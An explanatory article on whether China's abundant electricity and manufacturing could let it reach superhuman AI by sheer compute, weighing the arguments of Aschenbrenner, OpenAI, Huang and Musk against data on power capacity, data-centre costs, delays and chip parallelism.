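# Can a Country with Abundant Energy Reach Superhuman AI by Brute Force?

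## What is the brute-force argument, and who makes it?

The brute-force argument is that a country with plentiful electricity and strong manufacturing can reach superhuman AI mainly by adding chips and power, despite the inefficiency of using worse chips or cruder methods than its rivals. The country is nearly always China. Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. In late 2026, AI does this only in some fields, such as parts of mathematics. Forecasters, chief executives and company lobbyists in the United States have made versions of the argument since 2024, some assuming much more than others.

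### Compute, chips and power

Developers train an AI model by running a huge body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers. After each batch, a program changes the numbers slightly to improve the network's predictions. Inference means running the finished model, and every question a person types requires a little more calculation. Training and inference overlap more than they used to, because developers now also train a model by having it attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. In February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI developer xAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Elon Musk* that inference done for training already makes up most of training.

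Compute is the amount of calculation available for either job. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, uses the word more loosely for "chips deployed in data centers". Engineers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and chip speed in FLOP per second. An AI chip, or GPU, performs thousands of these operations at once. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. An "H100-equivalent" is a quantity of chips with the same raw speed as one H100. A hundred thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

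Data centres house chips and the networking, storage and cooling they need. A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough to work on one job together. Engineers measure a data centre's demand for electricity in gigawatts (GW), and a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. Musk's rule of thumb in the Patel interview was that 330,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips need about a gigawatt at the power station, or 3 kilowatts each. This is much more than the chip alone draws because it includes networking, storage, cooling for the hottest hour of the year, and spare generators to cover for those being serviced.

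### Five premises

Few people state the whole argument at once. Put together from its various tellings, it runs like this:

1. An AI model's capability rises with the compute that goes into it.
2. For the largest clusters, electricity and construction will be the limit, ahead of chips and money.
3. A country with abundant energy and heavy manufacturing can build power stations and data centres faster than its rivals.
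4. That country can obtain enough chips to fill them, and good enough ones.
5. The lead it gains will be decisive, meaning large enough to let it dominate all its rivals.

American firms can buy the best chips in the world but, on this account, struggle to power them (premise 2), whereas China can power almost anything but struggles to get the chips (premise 4). The argument therefore depends on China's chip shortage easing before America's power shortage does, because otherwise China's surplus power would give it little advantage.

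It also matters whether the claim is that a country could reach superhuman AI or that it would get there first. A country needs enough compute to reach it, but needs to outbuild everyone else only if it wants to get there first and hold an advantage afterwards.

### Aschenbrenner, June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest early statement of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, and the company had fired him two months earlier. He wrote that China's path would be to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

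China could by then make chips at 7nm. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number usually means more calculation per watt. The leading firms had moved on to 3nm, but Aschenbrenner argued that 7nm was good enough, because Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, used it and most of the gains in AI chips had come from better design. By his figures, Huawei's Ascend 910B, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes at 7nm, cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100. An H100 cost $20,000 to $25,000 and performed roughly three times as well. A Chinese buyer would therefore pay Huawei $17,000 for the same amount of calculation that cost about $7,500 from Nvidia, a little over twice as much.

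The penalty looks even smaller as a share of the cost of a whole data centre. Aschenbrenner estimated that making the processor, its memory and its packaging accounts for less than 20 per cent of what Nvidia charges, and that chips are 50 to 60 per cent of a data centre's cost. Manufacturing is then about 11 per cent of the total, so tripling its cost adds some 22 per cent, and even a tenfold rise only about doubles the total. This assumes that the seller does not mark up the extra cost, which is plausible for a firm with state backing. It also leaves out the extra chips, cabling and power that slower chips require, as he conceded in a footnote.

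He had no figure for how many 7nm chips China could produce, and he called this a critical open question. He acknowledged a dispute over SMIC's yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, and noted that Chinese firms still depended on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. He concluded only that he "wouldn't have high confidence" that China couldn't get ample compute for trillion-dollar clusters within a few years by spending a bit more, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that it will.

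He was firmer about construction. He wrote that the binding constraint on the largest clusters would be industrial mobilisation, above all supplying the 100 GW that a trillion-dollar cluster would draw. Musk puts average American electricity use at about 500 GW, so one such cluster would draw about a fifth as much. Aschenbrenner wrote that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total, while American projects were held up in environmental review and permitting. He thought it "quite plausible" that China could outbuild the US at this scale.

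Aschenbrenner never claimed that compute alone would be enough. He credited at least half of all progress in AI to better algorithms, which give the same capability for less compute. He expected Western laboratories to have a lead in algorithms that, within a few years, might be equivalent to a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. By his own estimates, brute force would fail unless China stole those algorithms. To make up a tenfold disadvantage against a 100 GW American cluster, China would need 1,000 GW, twice America's average electricity consumption, or 2,000 GW if its chips did half as much per watt. His argument therefore depends at least as much on theft as on construction.

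Aschenbrenner thought theft likely because security at American laboratories was so poor that stealing the key methods would be trivial. A thief might even take a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, instead of the methods. The standard objection is that stolen recipes are useless without tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pick up only by doing the work. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese teams already trained large models and so had the engineering skill. He argued that someone could explain what they lacked, such as a model's architecture and the right way to scale it up, in an hour-long call. This reply is persuasive for a single method, but less so for a laboratory's steady output of new ones, which a thief would have to keep stealing.

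The argument also requires that the Chinese leadership "wake up" to the technology and mobilise for it, which it had not done as of 2024, and that superhuman AI be worth the effort. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's military superiority over Iraq in 1991. He wrote to persuade the US government to lock down the laboratories and build its clusters at home, and portraying China as formidable helped his case. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to an Aalborg University course page. Such a fund stands to gain from the kind of build-out he predicted.

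### OpenAI's electron gap

OpenAI adopted the part of the argument about electricity. On 27 October 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House science office that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. Lehane (2025) called this difference the "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. OpenAI had used the phrase a month earlier in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), and it added the slogan "Electrons are the new oil" in its public post about the letter.

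Lehane put the American share at 12 per cent, directly after a sentence about global electricity growth, but America's 51 GW is 12 per cent of China's 429 GW, not of the world's additions. If China's 429 GW were a little over half of the world total, the American share would be nearer 6 per cent. The September paper took its gigawatts and its global shares from different agencies' statistics, which probably explains the confusion. The target of 100 GW a year would roughly double what America built in 2024, but it is less than a quarter of what China built that year.

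Lehane's version is much narrower than Aschenbrenner's. It rests on the claims that power limits AI and that China builds power faster (premises 2 and 3). He said America was ahead but could lose its lead through a shortage of electricity. His argument did not require China to have good chips, because it was about what Washington should do for American builders. His requests included wider tax credits for AI servers and data centres, grants and loans for manufacturers, faster permits and a federal reserve of copper and other materials. In September OpenAI had also asked for expanded federal loan guarantees to help AI firms buy American-made chips. It was then planning 10 GW of its own data centres at a cost of $500 billion, so the measures Lehane proposed to close the electron gap would have lowered its costs.

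### Huang's layers

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave his version of the argument at a Washington think tank on 3 December 2025. He described AI as a stack of five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. AI progress "does not start with GPUs", he said, but with the electricity and physical capacity to run them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Huang Says U.S. Risks Trailing China in AI Without Energy Reforms* (2025). He said China was ahead in energy and construction, and America in chips. An American data centre takes about three years to build, he said, whereas the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend" (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*). Huang later described the five layers himself in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026).

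A country can lead in one layer and trail in another, so the scheme by itself does not predict a winner. Huang predicted that China would win in remarks reported in Tom's Hardware's *'China is going to win the AI race'*. He blamed Western cynicism, China's easier access to energy and America's export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia wants to sell there, and Huang has long called those controls a failure. If energy decides the contest, withholding chips achieves less, which is a convenient conclusion for a chip seller. His commercial interest does not make him wrong about construction times, which can be checked independently.

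### Musk's forecasts

Musk went furthest, forecasting on a podcast released on 6 January 2026 that on current trends China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute'* (2026). He said China would have more power than anyone and would "figure out the chips". Fortune quoted him predicting at Davos later that month that the industry would soon produce more chips than it could power, perhaps within the year.

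Musk also predicted, in a post on 31 January, that Chinese electricity generation would pass three times America's in 2026 or 2027 (Pattnaik, 2026, *Musk*). He cited shares of world generation of 33.2 per cent for China and 14.2 per cent for the United States, a ratio of 2.3. To reach 3 by the end of 2027, Chinese output would have to grow about 13 percentage points a year faster than American output for two years.

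In an exchange transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Musk's hosts pressed him on whether power really was the limit. Musk reasoned that output of AI chips grows exponentially while power grows slowly and linearly, so chip output must eventually outgrow the power available to run the chips. One of the hosts, the investor Dave Blundin, doubted that chip output was growing exponentially, since he could see 20 million chips a year becoming only 22 or 25 million. He also argued that chips are so valuable that owners would find somewhere to plug them in, spreading them across the world for inference if no single site could take them all. Musk answered that the chips would get switched on eventually and that he was talking about the rate. Blundin's point still matters because a power shortage at one enormous site is a much smaller obstacle than a shortage everywhere.

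Musk's own later remarks weaken the forecast. He told Patel in February that "in the absence of breakthrough innovations in the US, China will utterly dominate", speaking of manufacturing, energy and AI together. But in the same interview he said that Chinese chipmakers lacked the machines of ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest circuits, and that he expected "pretty compelling chips in three or four years", which would mean adequate Chinese chips around 2029 or 2030. On the January podcast he had also said that better algorithms could make AI models about a hundred times more intelligent for their size on the same computers. If he is right, whoever finds those algorithms could overcome a very large deficit in compute.

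Musk also has a commercial interest in this argument. Tesla makes grid batteries, and he said in January that batteries could double the energy America gets from its existing power stations by charging at night and discharging by day. Tesla and SpaceX were each working towards producing 100 GW of solar cells a year, and SpaceX wanted to put data centres in orbit, a plan that makes most sense if power on the ground runs out. Fortune reported in March that Tesla was in talks to buy solar equipment from China.

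### Replies from China

Chinese commentators agreed with part of this and were less enthusiastic about the rest. In replies gathered by the financial news site investingLive, Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, treated Musk's forecast as a personal view that grew out of American constraints. He accepted that China's grid and its capacity to expand gave the country a relative advantage. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that foreign restrictions had sped up Chinese innovation and that customers were using Chinese chips for training as well as inference. The state newspaper Global Times cited a Morgan Stanley report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips had risen sharply and would keep rising through 2027.

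Wei speaks for companies that sell those chips, and both men had reason to portray American export controls as a failure. But in investingLive's account, they talked about reliable power, self-reliance and the use of AI in industry, and neither mentioned superhuman AI or winning by sheer quantity. The full brute-force argument, which includes a race and a decisive lead, is largely an American description of what China might do.

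### What usable compute depends on

The disagreements over power and chips come down to one identity:

usable compute = min(power available ÷ power per chip, number of chips) × speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

The first term is the number of chips a country can run. Dividing its available power by the power each chip draws, including cooling and other overheads, gives the number it could power, and "min" picks the smaller of that number and the number it owns. Musk reasoned the same way on the January podcast when he told his hosts to pick a date and ask whether chips, power, or conversion and cooling equipment would be the limit. The last factor accounts for chips spending much of their time idle, waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a real training run reaches only part of their rated speed.

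In an invented example, Country A has 3 GW for AI and 1.5 million chips that draw 3 kilowatts each. It can power only a million of them, and at 40 per cent of peak speed they provide as much compute as 400,000 chips running at peak. Country B has 30 GW but only 2 million chips, which also draw 3 kilowatts each, have a third of the peak speed and reach 30 per cent of it. They provide as much compute as 200,000 of A's chips running at peak, half of A's total. Doubling B's power would add no compute, but doubling its chips to 4 million would match A. B could keep adding chips until it had 10 million, which would use all 30 GW and provide two and a half times A's compute.

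For a country short of power, such as A, the identity simplifies to power multiplied by calculation per watt and by the share of peak speed. In that case, extra electricity can proportionally make up for inefficient chips. For a country short of chips, power drops out of the identity.

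## How much spare electricity is there, and what is it worth to AI?

China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world's output and 2.4 times America's, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. That is an average output of 1,210 GW. The US used 4,216 TWh in 2025, and the US Energy Information Administration expects that to rise to 4,306 TWh in 2026 and 4,370 TWh in 2027, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026).

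China's electricity consumption is pulling further ahead of America's, but slowly. It rose 3.7 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, according to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026), while the EIA forecast implies American growth of 2.1 per cent for the year. That gap is less than two percentage points, whereas Musk's forecast of a threefold Chinese lead by 2027 required a gap of about 13.

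### New power stations

Lehane's "electron gap" compares the installed capacity that China and the United States added in 2024, which was 429 GW and 51 GW. Installed capacity is the most electricity a country's power stations could produce at one moment if they all ran at full power. The gap grew in 2025, when China added 543 GW, including 311 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

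China added ten times as much power capacity as America in 2025 but will probably add only four or five times as much in 2026. Chinese developers installed about 124 GW of solar between January and October 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), down from 253 GW in the same months of 2025 (pv magazine, *Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2025). China's total capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). That is about 270 GW more than at the start of the year, and at that pace China would add about 325 GW in 2026. American developers planned a record 86 GW for the year, but 28 per cent of it is batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it.

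Beijing seems to expect the slower pace to roughly continue. Its energy plan for 2026 to 2030, issued on 25 June, sets a target of 5,400 GW by 2030, up from 3,890 GW in 2025, according to OPIS's *China Maps 2030 Clean Energy Targets, Power Market Reforms*. That is an increase of about 300 GW a year, a little over half of what China built in 2025 but three and a half times America's planned record.

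### From nameplate to usable power

Installed capacity, also called nameplate capacity, overstates how much electricity a country can use. A solar farm rated at 1 GW produces 1 GW around noon on a clear day and nothing at night. Engineers correct for this with the capacity factor, a plant's average output as a share of its maximum. According to WAM's report of the official data, Chinese plants averaged 2,406 running hours from January to October 2026. Those months had 7,296 hours, so the capacity factor was 33 per cent, down from 36 per cent a year earlier.

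Solar and wind explain part of the fall, because they make up a growing share of the fleet and displace coal. Coal and gas plants generated 0.1 per cent less electricity in the first ten months of 2026 than a year before, according to The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026), even though the country used more electricity. Curtailment also lowers the figure, because grid operators order wind and solar farms to cut their output when lines are full or nobody nearby wants the power.

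China's National Energy Administration expects demand to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, according to UDN's *新興產業推升需求 陸每年新增三個上海用電量*. That equals a constant 68 GW, and planners intend to meet it with about 300 GW of new capacity a year. On those figures, China needs more than four gigawatts of new nameplate capacity for each gigawatt of new average demand. American additions need a similar discount, since solar makes up 51 per cent of the capacity planned for 2026. Discounting both countries' additions changes the ratio between them much less than the totals.

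The location of spare power also matters, because China produces most of its energy in the west and consumes most of it in the east and centre. In June 2026 officials said summer supply was tight in some eastern, central and southern provinces and that transfers between regions would cover the need, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI生成5秒视频等同充满10部手机 国家能源局吁节约用电* (2026). The transfers run over ultra-high-voltage lines, which lose less power over long distances than ordinary ones. China had 43 such lines by July 2026 and could move more than 380 GW between regions, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026). The same article cites an S&P figure of 84 GW for the United States, whose grid consists of three largely separate networks. Global Times describes this as roughly half of China's capacity, but 84 is 22 per cent of 380, so the two numbers may measure different things. Either way,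 China can send far more power across the country than the United States can.

A country can also move the data centres to the power. A model can be trained far from its users, and sending data costs little. Officials quoted by Sing Tao Headline want energy-hungry industries to move west, so that China's western provinces export tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, as well as coal and electricity. In May a computing centre with its own supply of green power opened in Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia. Its electricity costs 0.36 yuan (about 5.4 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, which is 45 per cent of the price in eastern China, according to Global Times.

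### How much of it is spare?

Rui Ma, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, wrote after touring Chinese AI centres in 2025 that people there treated the availability of energy as a given. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reports this alongside an estimate by David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese electricity, that China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80 to 100 per cent. The reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand, and American regional grids usually run with about 15 per cent.

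Fishman's figure is too high if it means power that China can count on. China had 1,840 GW of wind and solar at the end of 2025, according to REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026), which leaves about 2,050 GW of other capacity, mainly coal, gas, hydroelectric and nuclear. That is 69 per cent more than China's average load of 1,210 GW. The margin over peak load must be a good deal smaller, because the peak is higher than the average and some plants are always under repair. A margin of 80 or 100 per cent is possible only if wind and solar are counted towards the peak, which might come on a still evening when they produce little.

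Officials use a much smaller number. The National Energy Administration wants dependable supply in 2030 to exceed peak load by at least 10 per cent and has set up a warning system around that threshold, according to UDN. The 10 per cent is a minimum, so the real margin may be higher. But that minimum is below the 15 per cent Fishman gave for America, and planners with double the capacity they needed would have little use for such a warning system.

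Fishman's claim about idle coal plants was better supported. He said China could use them if renewables fell behind AI's demand. "It's not preferable," he said, "but it's doable." REN21's figures put coal, gas and other thermal capacity at about 1,540 GW, which could in theory produce 13,500 TWh a year. Coal provided less than half of Chinese generation in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Business Times, so 60 per cent is a generous guess for the share from all thermal plants. That would be about 6,400 TWh a year, or 47 per cent of their theoretical maximum. Raising output to 60 per cent of that maximum would yield another 1,700 TWh a year.

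So China has little spare electricity when supply is tightest, but a great deal during the rest of the year. Data centres run day and night, so they would use most of the surplus outside those hours, but they would also add to the strain at the peak unless they cut back for those few hours or had batteries. Coal supply is also a constraint. A mine accident in May 2026 led to strict inspections in Shanxi, the main mining region, and a sharp fall in national coal output.

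IT之家's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%* reports that China's peak load broke its record four times in the summer of 2026, ending 50 GW higher than in 2025, and that the grid ran smoothly throughout. That account comes from the energy administration, which has an incentive to describe its summer as smooth. Still, 50 GW is large compared with what AI has needed so far. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads. Running them all year would take 263 TWh, about 2.5 per cent of what China generates in a year.

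### What data centres will need

Chinese computing centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6 per cent of national consumption, and officials expect about 800 TWh, or 6 per cent, in 2030, according to Global Times. American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent. The US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecasts 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent, for 2030 in its reference case. These totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments.

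Chinese computing would need another 630 TWh a year by 2030, a constant 72 GW. China's peak load rose by about two thirds of that amount between the summers of 2025 and 2026. According to UDN, computing accounts for about a sixth of the expected growth in national demand, so most of the new power stations will serve factories, cars and buildings. The forecast does not require growth to speed up. Going from 170 to 800 TWh in five years takes growth of about 36 per cent a year, and consumption by internet data services, a narrower category, rose 40.8 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, according to etnet.

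The American increase is smaller, 457 TWh over six years or a constant 52 GW, but it would fall on a grid that barely grew for two decades. The two American forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If 649 TWh is 11.8 per cent of consumption, total consumption in 2030 would be 5,500 TWh. To reach that from the EIA's 4,370 TWh for 2027, consumption would have to rise 8 per cent a year for three years. The EIA expects growth of 1.5 per cent in 2027. US consumption last grew at 5 per cent or more between the 1950s and the 1970s, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Either the laboratory has overestimated data centre demand or US consumption will grow much faster in the late 2020s than the EIA expects for 2027.

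### Is America really short of power?

Many American analysts assume that electricity is the bottleneck for AI. The Washington think tank CSIS calls it the "most acutely binding constraint" on the country's computing capacity in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI disagreed in a December 2025 newsletter. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists the newsletter under the line that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think".

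Optimists argue that America can build gas plants and solar farms quickly, and that companies spending enormous sums on chips will pay extra for the electricity to run them, according to *The real bottleneck* by fullmetalresearcher, which includes Epoch's newsletter among its sources. Data centre owners can also generate their own power on site, or "behind the meter". xAI did this in Memphis in 2024. Its data centre could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) from the grid when it opened, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines beside it, according to Works in Progress. Amazon has been developing a site in Texas with a private 7.65 GW gas plant, according to media reports cited by Global Times.

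The other resource is spare capacity in the existing grid. Operators build for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, and in 2024 some 42 per cent of capacity on the main Texas grid stood unused for half the time. Researchers at Duke University calculated that if large users cut their consumption by 0.5 per cent over a year, the grid would have room for nearly 100 GW of new demand, according to Mother Jones (2025). That is nearly twice the 52 GW that the Berkeley forecast implies, and it would require no new power stations. The cuts would last less than three hours on average. Data centres cannot all switch off on request, because some run services that people are using, but their owners can install batteries, postpone training runs or shift work to another region.

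RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) gives a wider range. RAND listed 66 barriers to new supply and picked 17 that the federal government could plausibly help to remove by 2030. It estimated that faster permits could release 16 to 54 GW, better rules for connecting plants to the grid 65 to 130 GW, better use of existing lines up to about 7 GW, and wider use of backup and on-site generators 11 to 106 GW. The total of 92 to 297 GW is a simple sum, and reaching the top of the range would require nearly every reform to succeed. Even 92 GW would cover the forecast growth in data centres if other users took less than half of it.

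America has so far done worse than these estimates of what it could do. Before a plant or a data centre can connect, the grid operator studies how it would change the flow of power and whether the lines need upgrading. The median new power station waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and the turbine maker GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026) reports that PJM, the largest American grid, came up 6.8 GW short of what it needs for reliability in an auction for power in 2028 and 2029.

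The length of the queues exaggerates the problem. In October 2025, data centres in Texas were requesting 143.5 GW of connections, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 GW. Many of these requests are speculative or duplicates, and developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of all requests since 2000. When new supply is short, old plants can also run harder to power data centres. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Rhodium Group, 2026) includes a high-demand scenario in which bottlenecks keep most new generation from arriving by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants fill the gap.

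On-site power also faces delays. SemiAnalysis reports that a permitting problem held up a gigawatt-scale site for Oracle and Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and that xAI avoided a similar problem in Tennessee by building its power plant across the state line in Mississippi. As of April 2026, Stargate had 0.3 GW running of the more than 9 GW that Epoch AI projected for 2029. But builders can be quick in favourable conditions. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build.

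Political obstacles may be harder to overcome than engineering ones. Texas had been one of the easiest places to build, but on 3 August 2026 its governor announced that he would halt the development of new data centres. Infobae's *Estados Unidos batirá en 2026 su tercer récord seguido* (2026) reports that the EIA then cut its forecast of growth in Texan demand in 2027 from 14 per cent to 6 per cent. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing stricter rules on data centres to protect consumers from higher bills, according to The Straits Times. Epoch's newsletter predates both events. Its argument about physical supply still looks sound, but companies cannot get past a moratorium by paying more, as they can to get a turbine.

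### What a year's delay costs

If America's shortage amounts mostly to delay, it matters how the cost of delay compares with the cost of expensive power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, built a financial model to compare the two. They modelled an imaginary 100 MW AI data centre in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, four in Europe, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. They did not include China.

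The model adds up twelve years of revenue, construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes, plus an estimate of what the business is worth at the end. It discounts later money at 6 per cent a year. The data centre uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, rents them out at about $10 an hour to begin with, keeps them 70 per cent busy and replaces them every four years. On these assumptions the American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

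| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity at one and a half times the price | $221 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20 per cent tariff on servers, 60 per cent of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

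A year's delay costs 25 per cent more than a doubling of the power price, because the full site earns nearly $200 million a month and spends less than 5 per cent of its revenue on electricity. One Wall Street analyst told the researchers that anyone with power to plug a chip into will find demand, "whatever the power costs".

Other estimates of electricity's share differ mostly because they measure it against a different total. Global Times reported that electricity often makes up more than 60 per cent of a data centre's operating costs, but those usually exclude chips, the biggest expense. Analysts at New Street Research, cited in the Carnegie paper, estimate that the wear and ageing of chips and servers costs about seven times as much a year as electricity. That would make electricity one eighth of the two combined, in line with the 10 to 15 per cent of total cost that researchers at the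 Dutch bank Rabobank give.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimated each country's time to power, meaning the time from project approval to running chips. Their estimates are 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are informed judgements. For America, they took 20 large projects from Epoch AI's database and found an average of 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 for sites on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 because the queues had lengthened and the sample probably favoured fast projects. Their estimate for sites on India's grid relies heavily on two projects by one company. The ranking of countries is also fragile, as one extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth. The paper appeared two months before the Texan halt.

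The model has other weaknesses as a test of the brute-force argument. It measures profit, while a government racing for superhuman AI might accept a loss. Its results depend heavily on rental prices, with a 5 per cent rise in revenue adding about 8.5 per cent to the site's value. If prices fell sharply, electricity would matter more and delay would matter less. Electricity would also matter more to an owner whose chips needed several times as much power for the same work. The modelled site, at 100 MW, is small beside the gigawatt sites now under construction, where on-site gas turbines are much harder to rely on.

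Delay is still harmful if a project doesn't need to make a profit. Chips that last four years lose a quarter of their useful life if they spend a year in a warehouse. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a site that opens a year late faces a record about 2.3 times as high as if it had opened on time.

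### Cheap power or fast power?

A 1 GW data centre running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so it saves $438 million a year in a country where electricity is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper. According to Works in Progress, Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW and cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's plan for 10 GW at $500 billion works out at $50 billion per gigawatt. The annual saving is therefore about 1 per cent of the cost of building the site.

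The saving on electricity is somewhat larger relative to the cost of replacing chips. Equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the capital cost, according to Bank of America research in the Carnegie paper. At $40 billion per gigawatt and a four-year equipment life, that is $8 billion a year, and the saving would cover 5.5 per cent of it. That would help any builder, but it would not make up for a large gap in the quality or number of chips.

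Delay costs much more than expensive power. If the Carnegie figure scales up evenly, a year's delay costs a 1 GW site $5.5 billion. Saving 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for twelve years is worth about $3.7 billion before tax, discounted at Carnegie's 6 per cent. A country with cheaper power would lose that whole advantage if it opened the site eight months later than its rival.

Electricity is about five cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper in China than in America, though the gap depends on the part of China. Rabobank puts American grid power for data centres at 9 to 9.5 cents and on-site power at 10 to 16.5 cents. Power in Zhongwei, at 5.4 cents, is about 4 cents cheaper than the American grid and 11 cents cheaper than the most expensive on-site power. By Global Times's ratio, power in eastern China costs about 12 cents, more than American grid power. Even the 11-cent gap would be worth only about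 $970 million a year per gigawatt, or 2 to 3 per cent of the capital cost. It is sensible for Americans to pay a premium to generate their own power, since this often lets them open a year or more sooner.

Abundant electricity therefore helps mainly by letting a country switch on new data centres without waiting. It is unclear how much faster China is at this, because Carnegie's researchers did not estimate its time to power, and Huang's remark about hospitals is no substitute for an estimate. The best evidence is indirect. China's grid took on 50 GW of extra peak load in a year, and its planners build transmission lines ahead of demand. Connecting data centres faster helps only if there are chips ready to install. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China already has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. While that holds, connecting a Chinese data centre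 sooner would add very little compute.

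## Can many weaker chips do the work of fewer better ones?

Many weaker chips can do the work of fewer better ones, but they need more electricity and cabling and have more breakdowns. These drawbacks grew in 2026. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, has staked its AI business on this approach. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, expects mainland China to trail in process nodes for a relatively long time. Xu (2025) explains in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that Huawei's answer is to connect thousands of chips so closely that they work as one computer.

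### Splitting a training run

Training runs in batches called steps. No chip can begin the next step without the updated parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), so one slow chip delays all the others.

A large model does not fit on one chip. LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bytes each they take up 3.2 terabytes (TB), the entire memory of 25 Ascend 910C chips, and training needs several times more room for intermediate results. Engineers therefore divide the work, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) lists five ways of doing so:

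- In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, work on different text, and average their proposed changes at the end of the step.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group.
- In tensor parallelism, chips share the multiplication inside a single layer and combine their partial results before the next layer can start.
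- In expert parallelism, chips hold different "experts", which are blocks of parameters. The model uses only a few experts for each token, and the token's data must travel to the chips that hold them.
- In context parallelism, chips divide up one long text, and each needs some of what the others have calculated.

All of this requires sending data between chips. Adding chips shortens the calculation but usually not the time spent sending data. Suppose a step takes 10,000 chips 10 seconds of calculation and 2 seconds of sending data. With 20,000 chips, the calculation takes 5 seconds and sending data still takes 2, so the cluster runs 1.7 times as fast, not twice. Now suppose the chips have a third of the speed. Thirty thousand of them match the original 10 seconds of calculation, but if their slower links need 4 seconds to send the data, the calculation must take only 8 seconds to match the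 original 12-second step. That takes 37,500 chips, a quarter more than the 30,000 needed to match raw speed. Engineers can hide part of the delay by sending data while the chips calculate, and doing this well is much of the skill in large-scale training.

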